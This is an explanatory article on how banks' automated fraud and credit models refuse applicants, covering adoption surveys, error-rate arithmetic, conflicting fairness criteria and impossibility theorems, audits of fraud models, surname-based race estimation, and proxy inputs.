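# Automated fraud and credit decisions: how refusals can widen inequality between groups

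## The checks on an applicant and the errors they make

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to help decide who may open or keep an account and who may borrow. A fraud model estimates how likely an application, account or payment is to be fraudulent, for instance because someone is using a stolen or invented identity. A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Both make mistakes, some of which shut out people who were honest or would have repaid.

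The mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Three claims about this are easily confused: that banks refuse a group more often, that they wrongly refuse it more often, and that the refusals leave it poorer. A group can face more refusals without facing more wrongful ones if more fraudsters apply in its members' names or if its members have lower incomes. A wrongful refusal may also do little harm, since the person may get the same account from another bank the next day. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) warn that consistently denying credit to one group may widen existing gaps in wealth. They give this as a reason to test fraud models for fairness, but they did not measure the effect.

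### How many banks use such models

Official surveys mostly count "AI", a category that poorly matches the models at issue. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, reports that 92% of EU banks use AI. The EBA's list of uses includes credit scoring, fraud detection and remote identity checks, but also preparing the minutes of meetings. In the UK, 86% of the 196 financial firms that answered a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed over that time. At most 9% of the firms that answered the full survey expected to use AI agents, systems that carry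 out tasks with some independence, to approve customer outcomes within the coming year.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 67% of all the large banks that reported having AI credit scoring in production, and about 26% of those that reported having AI fraud detection in production. That implies totals of roughly 15 banks for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ECB's 2024 data covered 110 large banks. If the totals come from the same group of banks, about one large bank in three was using AI against fraud and about one in seven was using it to score borrowers. Cambridge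 Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives much higher shares, 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, but it includes pilots.

These figures all probably miss a good deal of automated scoring. Singh and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for scoring borrowers, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank that refuses people using a decades-old scoring formula could truthfully tell a surveyor that it has no AI in lending.

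### One application from form to account

The checks below follow a typical sequence for an online application for a current account that comes with a credit card. Banks differ in the order, and some run several checks at once.

Identity verification comes first. The applicant enters a name, date of birth, address and phone number, and often photographs an identity document and their own face. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and checks the details against outside records. It returns a match, a mismatch or an uncertain result. If the result is uncertain, staff can usually accept other proof by phone, by post or in a branch.

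The fraud model then scores the application. Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, describe the inputs at one large consumer bank. Some come from the form, such as employment status. Software derives others, such as whether the phone number is valid or how many people have applied from the same postcode. The bank wants to stop fraudsters who will either run the card up to its limit soon after the account opens or use the account to receive illicit payments. It bears the whole loss because it cannot trace who was behind the false identity. This bank rejects applications whose score is high enough.

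In other cases a person may step in. The banks in the ECB workshops said that expert investigators follow up fraud alerts, and all of them kept some human involvement. At some banks, however, this meant that a person reviewed decisions afterwards, for instance when a client complained. An honest applicant who goes elsewhere instead of complaining never reaches that check.

In some countries, including the United States, the bank also buys a report from an account-screening agency, a company that records accounts that other banks closed over unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud. Staff at the new bank may be allowed to overlook a bad entry, but they cannot correct it.

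Next, the credit model takes the applicant's history of borrowing and repayment from a credit bureau, along with income and existing debts, and produces a score that corresponds to a probability of default. The score is less reliable for a thin file, a credit record with too few entries to predict repayment well. The bank uses the score to decide whether to grant the card and with what limit. Banks in the ECB workshops reported that credit models support human decisions except on small retail loans, which they automate "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another. A card attached to a new current account is among the smallest retail loans, so the decision on this applicant may well involve no human. At some banks that report having a "human in the loop", the human only explains the credit decision to customers who ask.

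The checks continue after approval. Monitoring software tracks the amount, frequency and counterparty of payments and raises an alert when the pattern looks unusual. The bank can then hold the payment or freeze the account until an investigator reviews it. An error at this stage can cut an honest customer off from money already in the account, which may hurt more than never having had the account.

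The 13 banks mainly used models built from decision trees for both credit and fraud, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. None had adopted generative AI for either purpose. Singh and colleagues report that none of the banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. This keeps the model stable enough to audit, but a model that errs against some group will probably keep doing so until staff notice and retrain it.

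### Genuine applicants and good borrowers

A fraud model and a credit model can support opposite decisions on the same application because they predict different things. A nurse who has paid her bills on time for twenty years is an excellent credit risk. Her record also makes her identity worth stealing, so an application in her name may get both a good credit score and a high fraud-risk score. A student who has missed three card payments may be who he claims to be and still be refused a card because of his credit risk.

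A wrongful refusal therefore means something different in fraud and credit checks. In a fraud check, it means the bank mistook an honest applicant for a fraudster. Whether the applicant was honest is already a fact on the day of the application, even if nobody at the bank knows it. In a credit check, it means the bank refused someone who would have repaid, which is a claim about a loan that was never made.

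Banks seldom discover either error, since they see true outcomes only for the applicants they accept. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Jesus and colleagues could count errors because the bank whose data they used had done only minimal screening beforehand, under money-laundering rules and the card's age and residence conditions. A bank whose fraud model has been rejecting people for years doesn't have such complete records.

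### Turning a score into a decision

A fraud score has no effect until the bank chooses a threshold. With two thresholds, the bank can approve applications with low scores, ask for more proof when the score is in the middle, and refuse applications with high scores. Lowering a threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. To catch more fraud while flagging fewer honest people, the bank needs a better model or better data.

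Banks that buy fraud models typically limit the share of honest applicants that the model may wrongly flag. Jesus and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 5% of honest applicants exceed, then measured how much of the fraud scored above it. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, used the same 5% limit with more than 500,000 real applications to open an account. They set each threshold on one batch of applications and applied it unchanged to another, as a bank has to do with live applicants. The 5% is therefore a target, and the actual share may be higher among the next month's applications, especially as fraudsters change their habits to get past the model.

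### Counting the errors

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications and 1% of them are fraudulent. That rate is realistic. The monthly fraud rate ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% in the data of Jesus and colleagues, and there were about 99 honest applications for every fraudulent one in the data of Cruz and colleagues. Suppose also that the model flags 5% of the honest applications and half of the fraudulent ones, and that the bank refuses everyone it flags.

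| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants whom the model flags, here 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. The true positive rate is the share of fraudulent applications that it flags, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, here 500 out of 5,450, or about 9%. About 91% of the refusals in this example are therefore mistakes, though people often misread a 5% false positive rate as meaning that 5% of refusals are.

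The cause is the rarity of fraud, as the formula for precision makes plain:

precision = (true positive rate × fraud rate) ÷ [(true positive rate × fraud rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − fraud rate))]

Honest applicants outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number of people. A better model therefore helps less than one might expect. The standard models that Cruz and colleagues trained caught about 68% of the fraud at the 5% limit, which would raise precision in this example to 12%. Catching all the fraud at that limit would raise it to only 17%.

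Precision also depends on the fraud rate, even when the model stays the same. With the same two error rates, precision rises from about 8% to about 13% as the fraud rate rises from 0.85% to 1.5%. A group's fraud rate includes applications by outsiders who impersonate its members, so an increase in thieves posing as pensioners raises the fraud rate for pensioners even if no pensioner has committed fraud.

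Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The model in the table is right 94.55% of the time. A bank that approved everybody would be right 99% of the time but stop no fraud. Raising the true positive rate from 50% to 68%, a large improvement for any bank, would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to accuracy. Accuracy also counts a fraud let through and an honest person turned away as the same kind of mistake, though they harm different people.

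### Why banks limit false positives

Both research teams justify the limit by pointing out that a bank may lose honest customers when it refuses them. But fraud is also expensive, and Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few percentage points in a model's performance often means millions in losses. In the table, the bank turns away 9.9 honest applicants for each fraud it stops, so roughly speaking, its refusals save money on average if a fraud costs it more than about ten times what an honest customer brings in. That is quite possible when the account comes with a credit line. A precision of 9% can therefore be profitable for the bank, but this calculation leaves out any harm to the 4,950 honest applicants it refuses.

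The bank could instead ask those people for more proof, which is kinder, but for some applicants it has the same result as a refusal. FICO's *Do Identity Checks Stop People from Opening Bank Accounts?* reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the credit-scoring company commissioned. In it, 10% said they would give up on an application if the bank asked them to finish it by phone, by post or in a branch, and another 12% said they would try a competitor. At those rates, 495 of the honest people in the example would give up and 594 would go to another bank. The true figures may be lower, because these are stated intentions and FICO sells products meant to make such checks easier.

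### Protected groups

A model can stay within a limit on its overall false positive rate and still wrongly flag one group more often than another. If 80% of the honest applicants in the example were under 50 and 20% were older, a model that flagged 4% of the honest younger applicants and 9% of the honest older ones would meet the bank's 5% limit exactly. The bank would then refuse 3,168 honest younger people and 1,782 honest older people, but its usual performance report, which gives one rate for everybody, would show the same 5% as if both groups had equal error rates.

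Discrimination law forbids or restricts decisions based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex or age. People who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. The US legal term "disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when a bank sets a stricter fraud threshold for everyone over 50. "Disparate impact", also a US legal term, means that a neutral rule harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. Removing age from the model's inputs would rule out the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but the gap between 4% and 9% could remain because other inputs, such as time at an address, tend to vary with age.

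## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

A fraud model that flags 4% of honest younger applicants and 9% of honest older ones may be fair by one criterion and unfair by another. Some conflicts between criteria are mathematically unavoidable, so whoever runs the model has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

### The main criteria

A model satisfies a criterion below if the probability in the second column is the same for every group. Y = 1 means that an application is bad (fraudulent in a fraud check, or for a loan that would end in default in a credit check), and Y = 0 means that it is good. R = 1 means that the bank refuses the application. G is the applicant's group, S is the score, and L is a set of characteristics that the bank may legitimately consider, such as income.

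| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | Whom it protects in a fraud check | Whom it protects in a loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(R = 1 given G) | All applicants, honest or not | All applicants, whatever their risk |
| Conditional demographic parity | P(R = 1 given L, G) | Applicants with similar files | Applicants with, say, similar incomes |
| Predictive equality (in lending, "equal opportunity") | P(R = 1 given Y = 0, G) | Honest people, from refusal as fraudsters | People who would repay, from refusal |
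| Equal true positive rates (in fraud detection, "equal opportunity") | P(R = 1 given Y = 1, G) | People whose names or cards thieves use | People who would default, from debts they cannot repay |
| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two | Both of those sets of people | Both of those sets of people |
| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given R = 1, G) | Flagged people, from suspicion on weaker evidence | Refused people, from refusal on weaker evidence |
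| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, G), for every score s | Anyone whose score a bank reads as a probability | The same |

Demographic parity is the simplest measure to check. Lenders usually express it as the adverse impact ratio. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) defines this ratio as the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. If a lender approves 45% of the protected group and 60% of the reference group, the ratio is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, counts as evidence of adverse impact. People who test lending models often use this rule too.

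The four-fifths rule works badly for fraud checks because banks approve nearly everybody. If a bank refuses 4% of younger people and 9% of older people, the approval rates are 96% and 91%, and their ratio is 0.95, well above the required 0.8. The bank could refuse 23% of older applicants, almost six times the rate for younger ones, and still pass. Comparing refusal rates instead would expose the gap.

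Demographic parity also does not account for real differences in fraud rates between groups. M Y, Ravindran and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, studied online payments at the software company Adobe, where fraud rates varied widely between countries. They point out that equal refusal rates would force a firm to either let many fraudsters through or decline many genuine customers.

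Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as men and women who both have jobs and similar credit histories. Any departure from it is called conditional demographic disparity. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, prefer this measure for many uses, partly because of the selective labels problem. Unlike the other criteria, the two parity measures don't require data on outcomes, so a bank can compute them for every applicant from its own records.

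Choosing L is difficult. If a fraud model penalizes people who have recently moved, and the bank compares only people who have been at their address equally long, the measure will not show any harm the penalty does to a group that moves often. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats whatever it adjusts for as free of bias, or at least as outside the modeller's control.

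### Two meanings of "equal opportunity"

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates across groups, but the meaning of "positive" depends on the task. In lending, it usually means repayment, so equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. In fraud detection, "positive" means fraud, and *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) uses equal opportunity to mean catching the same share of fraud in each group. A bank could therefore truthfully report equal opportunity in its fraud model while flagging honest members of one group twice as often as those of another.

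For an honest person facing a fraud check, predictive equality is the equivalent of equal opportunity in lending. The term comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). Equal true positive rates also matter, but to victims of fraud. If a model misses a larger share of the fraud on women's cards than on men's, women get less protection from thieves.

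A model with equalized odds would protect honest applicants and victims of fraud equally. M Y and colleagues object that this gives equal importance to two mistakes whose costs differ, and that exact equality is impractical when traffic and fraud patterns change daily. They accept a model if each country's error rates are within a set number of standard deviations of the average across countries. Their experiments used two. That may be workable for a hundred countries, but with only two groups every model passes, because each group's rate is always within two standard deviations of the pair's average.

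### Precision and calibration

Calibration and equal precision both concern how likely applicants are to be fraudulent, given their score or a flag, but a calibrated score can still produce unequal precision. Chouldechova (2017) explains why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a bank flags applicants with either of two scores, one meaning a 5% chance of fraud and the other a 20% chance, and both scores are accurate for both groups of applicants. If the flagged members of one group are split evenly between the two scores, 12.5% of them are fraudulent. If nine in ten flagged members of the other group have the lower score, the figure is 6.5%, so a flag is weaker evidence against people in that group.

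Every criterion in the table except calibration depends on the threshold as well as the model. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, note that a lender can therefore make the same model look more or less fair by moving its cutoff. They propose comparing the whole distribution of prediction errors across groups instead. On US mortgage data, all four types of model they tried failed their test of equal errors. But mortgage data of this kind record lenders' decisions, not whether refused applicants would have repaid, so an "error" is a disagreement with a past lender's decision, which may have been unfair.

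### The arithmetic behind the conflict

The best-known dispute over these criteria comes from criminal justice and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct, and Chouldechova proved that this conflict was unavoidable because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

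Her result is an identity that holds for fraud as well, and it is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for precision. Write p for a group's fraud rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV ("positive predictive value") for precision. The ratio of honest to fraudulent applications among those flagged is then

(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p]

and solving for the false positive rate gives

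FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates depend only on their fraud rates. The group with the higher fraud rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the model raises no false alarms or catches no fraud.

Suppose groups A and B each submit 100,000 applications, 2% of A's and 1% of B's are fraudulent, and the model has a precision of 10% and a true positive rate of 50% for both groups.

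| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Honest applications | 98,000 | 99,000 |
| Honest and flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| False positive rate | 9.2% | 4.5% |

This model treats the groups identically by two of the criteria, but an honest member of group A is about twice as likely to be turned away. Since the fraud rate counts impersonation, group A may consist of honest people whose names attract thieves. They suffer from both the impersonation and the bank's response to it.

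The bank can lower group A's false positive rate to 4.5%, but only by giving up equal precision or equal fraud detection across the two groups. If it still catches half the fraud in both groups, precision in group A rises to about 18%, and a flagged member of group B is more likely to be innocent than a flagged member of group A. If it keeps precision at 10% in both groups, it catches only about 25% of the fraud in group A, so the group that thieves target most gets the least protection.

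Chouldechova also shows that when a flag brings a penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent members of two groups equals the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a wrongful refusal costs an honest person $100, honest members of group A lose on average about $4.60 more per application than those of group B. The average difference is small, but the losses fall entirely on the few honest people whom the bank refuses, and a person who applies to several banks that use similar models may lose money several times.

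### A conflict that no threshold can fix

One might hope to avoid the problem by judging the scores themselves, before any threshold turns them into refusals. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work either. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 10%, one in ten is in fact a fraudster.
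- Honest people have the same average score in every group.
- Fraudsters have the same average score in every group.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same fraud rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its fraud rate, p. If honest applications score h on average and fraudulent ones score f, then p = (1 − p)h + pf, which rearranges to p(1 + h − f) = h. Two groups with different values of p can share the same h and f only if both sides equal zero, which means h = 0 and f = 1, or perfect prediction.

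If 2% of applications in group A and 1% in group B are fraudulent, and calibrated scores average 20% for fraudulent applications in both groups, then honest people's scores average 1.6% in group A and 0.8% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. They measure nearness by absolute difference, and fraud rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point. A fraud model can therefore come close to meeting all three conditions by this measure while honest people in one group get scores that average twice as high as those in the other.

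A bank might then try to keep calibration and equalize just one type of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that this is possible, but that no method does it better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. Randomizing means ignoring what the bank knows about some customers to equalize an error rate between groups, which few banks would want to explain to those customers.

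### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorems are less troubling than they look because equal error rates are a poor goal. They would have a bank estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and apply the same threshold to everyone. If correct decisions carry no cost or benefit, the paper's formula for the best threshold is the cost of refusing an honest applicant divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of admitting a fraudster. When a fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

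Such a rule treats equally risky people equally but generally produces unequal error rates. Suppose that every applicant has either a 1% or a 10% chance of being a fraudster, and that the higher-risk applicants make up a fifth of group A and a tenth of group B. If the bank refuses all the higher-risk applicants, precision is 10% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 18.5% in group A and 9.2% in group B. To equalize the false positive rates, the bank would have to refuse some members of group B with a 1% risk or accept some members of group A with a 10% risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination happens at the margin, where the bank draws the line, but an error rate also averages over people far from that line.

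Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best way to achieve predictive equality, meaning equal false positive rates, is to set a different threshold for each group. Using data from Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that detaining everyone above a 25% risk of violent reoffending was best for society. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would harm both groups, since courts would detain white people who posed too little risk and release black people who were likely to harm others in their own communities.

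They add that a bank or court can lower a group's false positive rate by making its predictions about that group less accurate. In the example above, if the bank threw away the information that separates the two types in group A, every member would score 2.8%. Nobody would be over the threshold, so the false positive rate would fall to zero, but the bank would catch no fraud in the group. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of black defendants until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants, which left the scores barely better than random. An influx of low-risk applicants would also lower a group's rate, even though the bank would treat everyone else in the group as before.

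They criticise calibration nearly as strongly. A bank that wanted to avoid black borrowers could score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy black applicants who lived in riskier areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts.

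These are strong arguments against defining fairness as equal error rates, but weaker reasons for a bank to ignore a gap in false positive rates, especially in fraud. The case for a single threshold assumes that the bank knows people's true risks. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that an inaccurate model always departs somewhat from the single-threshold ideal, and that the departure tends to shrink as accuracy improves. If the model is poor, a single threshold guarantees less than it seems to, because two people with the same score may have quite different risks.

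A second weakness concerns who is harmed by mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single threshold can be best for each group considered separately when the harms and benefits stay within the group, as in lending, where the borrower benefits from the loan and suffers from a default. Fraud at account opening doesn't meet this condition, because the bank bears the loss, the thief may come from any group, and the honest applicant who shares a risk profile with the thief's victims gets nothing in return for being refused. Their argument also assumes that an error harms everyone equally, which is false if members of one group have fewer other banks to turn to.

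Other scholars defend error rates as evidence of unfairness, even if not as its definition. Caro and colleagues cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives is morally significant and can suggest that a system is unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that a single threshold may be wrong when decisions have wider effects. They give the example of lending, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they doubt that equal error rates would bring this about.

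A gap in false positive rates is therefore best treated as a measure of how much more often one group's honest customers are wrongly flagged. The cause could be a bad model, a stricter standard or a real difference in fraud, and the bank has to look at calibration, accuracy and fraud rates in each group to find out.

### Equal approval with unequal accuracy

Caro and colleagues argue that US regulators, courts and lenders have focused almost entirely on gaps between groups in loan approvals and prices, and have neglected "differential validity", where a model predicts repayment better for some groups than for others.

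Their main example is a lender that uses an excellent score for one group and flips a coin for the other. If each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, and the lender approves 50 from each, the adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1. All 50 good borrowers in the first group get loans, but only about 25 in the second do, and the second group's other 25 loans go to people who will default. The second group is worse off because about half of its creditworthy applicants are refused credit and about a quarter of all its applicants take on debts they can't repay.

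A credit score based on a thin file has some of the randomness of a coin flip. Caro and colleagues doubt that competition will fix this. A lender has a reason to avoid lending to people who default, because it loses money on them, but it doesn't bear the full social cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Better data on a small group may also cost more to collect than the extra loans would earn. They support their view by citing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, whose stated purpose is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

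Equal accuracy and equal approval rates can conflict. Caro and Nelson (2024) point out in an earlier draft of *The Arity of Disparity* that when groups repay at different rates, a lender can equalize approvals only by making its accuracy unequal. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 60 of 100 in another, a lender with perfect foresight approves 80 and 60. To approve 70 of each, it has to refuse ten applicants in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who will default. They would let lenders trade one disparity against the other within a limit tied to the model's overall performance.

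The proposal has two difficulties. The first is infra-marginality. For concreteness, Caro and colleagues measure accuracy by the approval rate among people who would repay. This is an error rate, so a group with more borrowers near the threshold will score worse even if the lender's information about it is just as good. The coin-flip example avoids this problem only because both groups repay equally often. The second difficulty is selective labels. To estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, Caro and Nelson suggest using their records on other loans, their records with competing lenders, or a lottery in which the lender approves some of them at random. The lottery would give the cleanest estimate, but the lender would have to make some loans it expects to go bad.

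### An audit of models that screen payments

Kamalaruban and colleagues applied many of these criteria to models that screen card payments, and they describe their work as the first published bias audit of such models. Most of the researchers worked at Featurespace, which sells fraud-detection software and funded the research. They trained decision-tree models on two artificial datasets and compared results for men and women. One dataset simulated 1,000 cardholders over two years, and the other simulated 2,000 cardholders over several decades.

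The researchers first set one threshold for everybody, at the point where the model raised five false alarms for each fraud it caught. They then measured the gap between men and women on each criterion and treated any gap above 0.05 as significant, a cutoff taken from earlier research. The model caught similar shares of fraud for men and women. Gaps in false positive rates and precision also looked negligible until the researchers divided each gap by the larger of the two rates.

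Normalization matters because fraud is rare. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, a model with five false alarms per caught fraud has a false positive rate of at most about 1%. Suppose women make half the payments and receive all the false alarms. The false positive rate would be about 2% for women and zero for men, a gap of 0.02. An auditor using a cutoff of 0.05 would pass the model, even though the normalized gap would be 1, the largest possible.

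Some of the normalized gaps may come from the identity rather than from defects in the models. In the second dataset, fraud rates for men and women differed by about 10% of the larger rate. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, this difference alone would produce a gap of about 10% in false positive rates, twice the cutoff. In the first dataset, the difference in fraud rates was only 2.4%, too small to explain a significant gap this way.

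The result also depended on where the researchers put the threshold. They tried separate thresholds for men and women, set so that both groups had the same number of false alarms per caught fraud. When they allowed few false alarms, the share of fraud caught differed significantly between the groups. In the second dataset, the gap was significant even at five false alarms per caught fraud, where the single threshold had shown no significant gap. Removing gender from the inputs didn't reduce the gaps, probably because other inputs reveal it.

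The main weakness is that software generated the cardholders and their fraud, so the simulators' designers either built in any difference between men and women or produced it by accident. Kamalaruban and colleagues take the agreement between the two datasets as a sign that their findings are robust. That agreement supports their point about measurement, which is largely arithmetic, but it gives little reason to think that real banks flag men and women at different rates. The researchers also tested only gender, and they counted individual payments instead of tracking how often the same person was blocked.

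### Estimating race when nobody has recorded it

All these measures require the bank to know which group each person belongs to. Banks record age and often sex, but outside US mortgage lending they seldom record race. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that privacy concerns and regulation often restrict access to such data, and that researchers have estimated race from surname and location instead.

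The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census tables that give the racial make-up of people with each common surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1 across all races. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and that an area contains 0.03% of the country's black population and 0.01% of its white population. The product for black is then three times the product for white, so BISG gives a person with that surname in that area a 75% probability of being black.

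The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is false where, for instance, people of one national origin cluster in certain districts. The tables also go out of date, contain little data on rare names, and mislead when people take a spouse's surname. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so estimates for them depend heavily on address and are least reliable in mixed neighbourhoods.

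These errors don't cancel out when a bank averages over thousands of applicants. One approach assigns each person to a race only if the probability exceeds some cutoff, such as 80%. The black applicants who pass that cutoff live mostly in segregated areas, and if those areas are also poorer, the measured gap may reflect income as much as race. The other approach counts a person with a 75% probability of being black as three-quarters black and one-quarter white, which can hide a gap. For example, if every applicant in a group has a 50% probability of being black, and the bank wrongly flags 10% of the black applicants and 4% of the white ones, this method assigns half of every flag to each race and gives a rate of 7% for both.

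A fraudulent application uses either a stolen identity or an invented one. When the identity is stolen, BISG estimates the victim's race rather than the thief's, which suits a fraud rate that counts impersonations by the victim's group. An invented identity has no race, but each one that BISG classifies still adds a fraud to some group's total.

Fairness measures are also less reliable for small groups. If 1% of 1,000 applications from a minority group are fraudulent, the true positive rate rests on only ten cases. Catching seven of them instead of five raises it from 50% to 70%. Errors in deciding who belongs to the group add further uncertainty.

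## Why fraud models flag honest people in some groups more often

Researchers disagree about whether unequal error rates come from the data or the models. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* that these rates come from the interaction between the two. The same type of model may treat two groups alike on one dataset and very differently on another. Later research on bias in models of account-opening fraud starts from this paper and the one by Jesus and colleagues, which shares several of its authors.

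### An experiment with invented groups

Real groups differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a gap. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing two groups. They took more than 500,000 real applications from the website of a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent, and labelled each applicant A or B. They controlled how the groups differed by choosing how to assign the labels and, in one case, by adding two made-up inputs.

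The researchers made ten versions of the data for each condition, because a single random labelling might produce a gap by chance. On each version, they trained logistic regression, a neural network and four kinds of model built from decision trees, with 50 combinations of settings for each. They trained the models on the first six months of applications and used them to score the last two months, at a threshold that flagged 5% of all honest applicants. For each version, they kept the settings that caught the most fraud, as a bank probably would, and divided group A's error rates by group B's. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

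They also compared models that used the group label as an input with models that did not. None of the models was designed to treat the groups equally.

### Fraud in a group's name

A model that has an applicant's group among its inputs will usually take that group's fraud rate into account. By Bayes' rule,

odds that this application is fraudulent = odds of fraud in the group × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times as common the applicant's other details are among the group's fraudsters as among its honest members. Suppose that 1.8% of applications in older people's names are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% for younger people, and that the bank refuses anyone with at least a 4% chance of being a fraudster. An older applicant crosses that line with a likelihood ratio of 2.3, but a younger applicant crosses it only at 4.6. If two honest people both have a ratio of 3,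 the bank refuses the older one and accepts the younger one.

Fraud models may flag honest older applicants more often because a group's fraud rate includes cases in which thieves impersonated its members. Jesus and colleagues found higher fraud rates among older applicants and suggest that thieves may prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. This explanation is plausible, but they give no figures on impersonation.

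To test the effect of fraud rates, Pombal and colleagues assigned the labels so that group A had two or four times the fraud rate of group B. As Chouldechova's identity would suggest, the models wrongly flagged honest people in A more often but missed a larger share of the fraud in B. Both honest people in A and people in B whose names thieves had used therefore had reason to complain.

Either hiding the group label from the models or equalizing the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to close this gap in both error rates.

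Hiding the label worked because of how the researchers had assigned it. They looked only at whether an application was fraudulent, so honest members of A and B had the same mix of incomes, addresses and phone numbers, apart from chance. In symbols, with X for the other inputs,

P(X given Y, G) = P(X given Y)

A model that uses only X then gives honest people in both groups the same distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of them in each group. Precision still differs between the groups when their fraud rates are unequal, as follows from the identity.

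### Inputs that stand in for the group

Real groups usually differ in the inputs a model uses. Older people, for example, tend to have lived at their address longer. If thieves often pose as older people, long residence also becomes more common among fraudulent applications, and a model that isn't given age can penalize long residence instead. An input that stands in for group membership is called a proxy. The penalty also falls on people outside the group who share the trait, such as a 30-year-old who has always lived in the family home.

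*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) gives an idea of how much of a gap can remain. It describes a neural network trained on synthetic bank applications that Jesus and colleagues published. Age strongly influenced the network's scores and was closely tied to other useful inputs, including how long an applicant had lived at a previous address. The researchers then added a penalty during training that stopped the network from responding to age itself, so changing only an applicant's age no longer changed the score.

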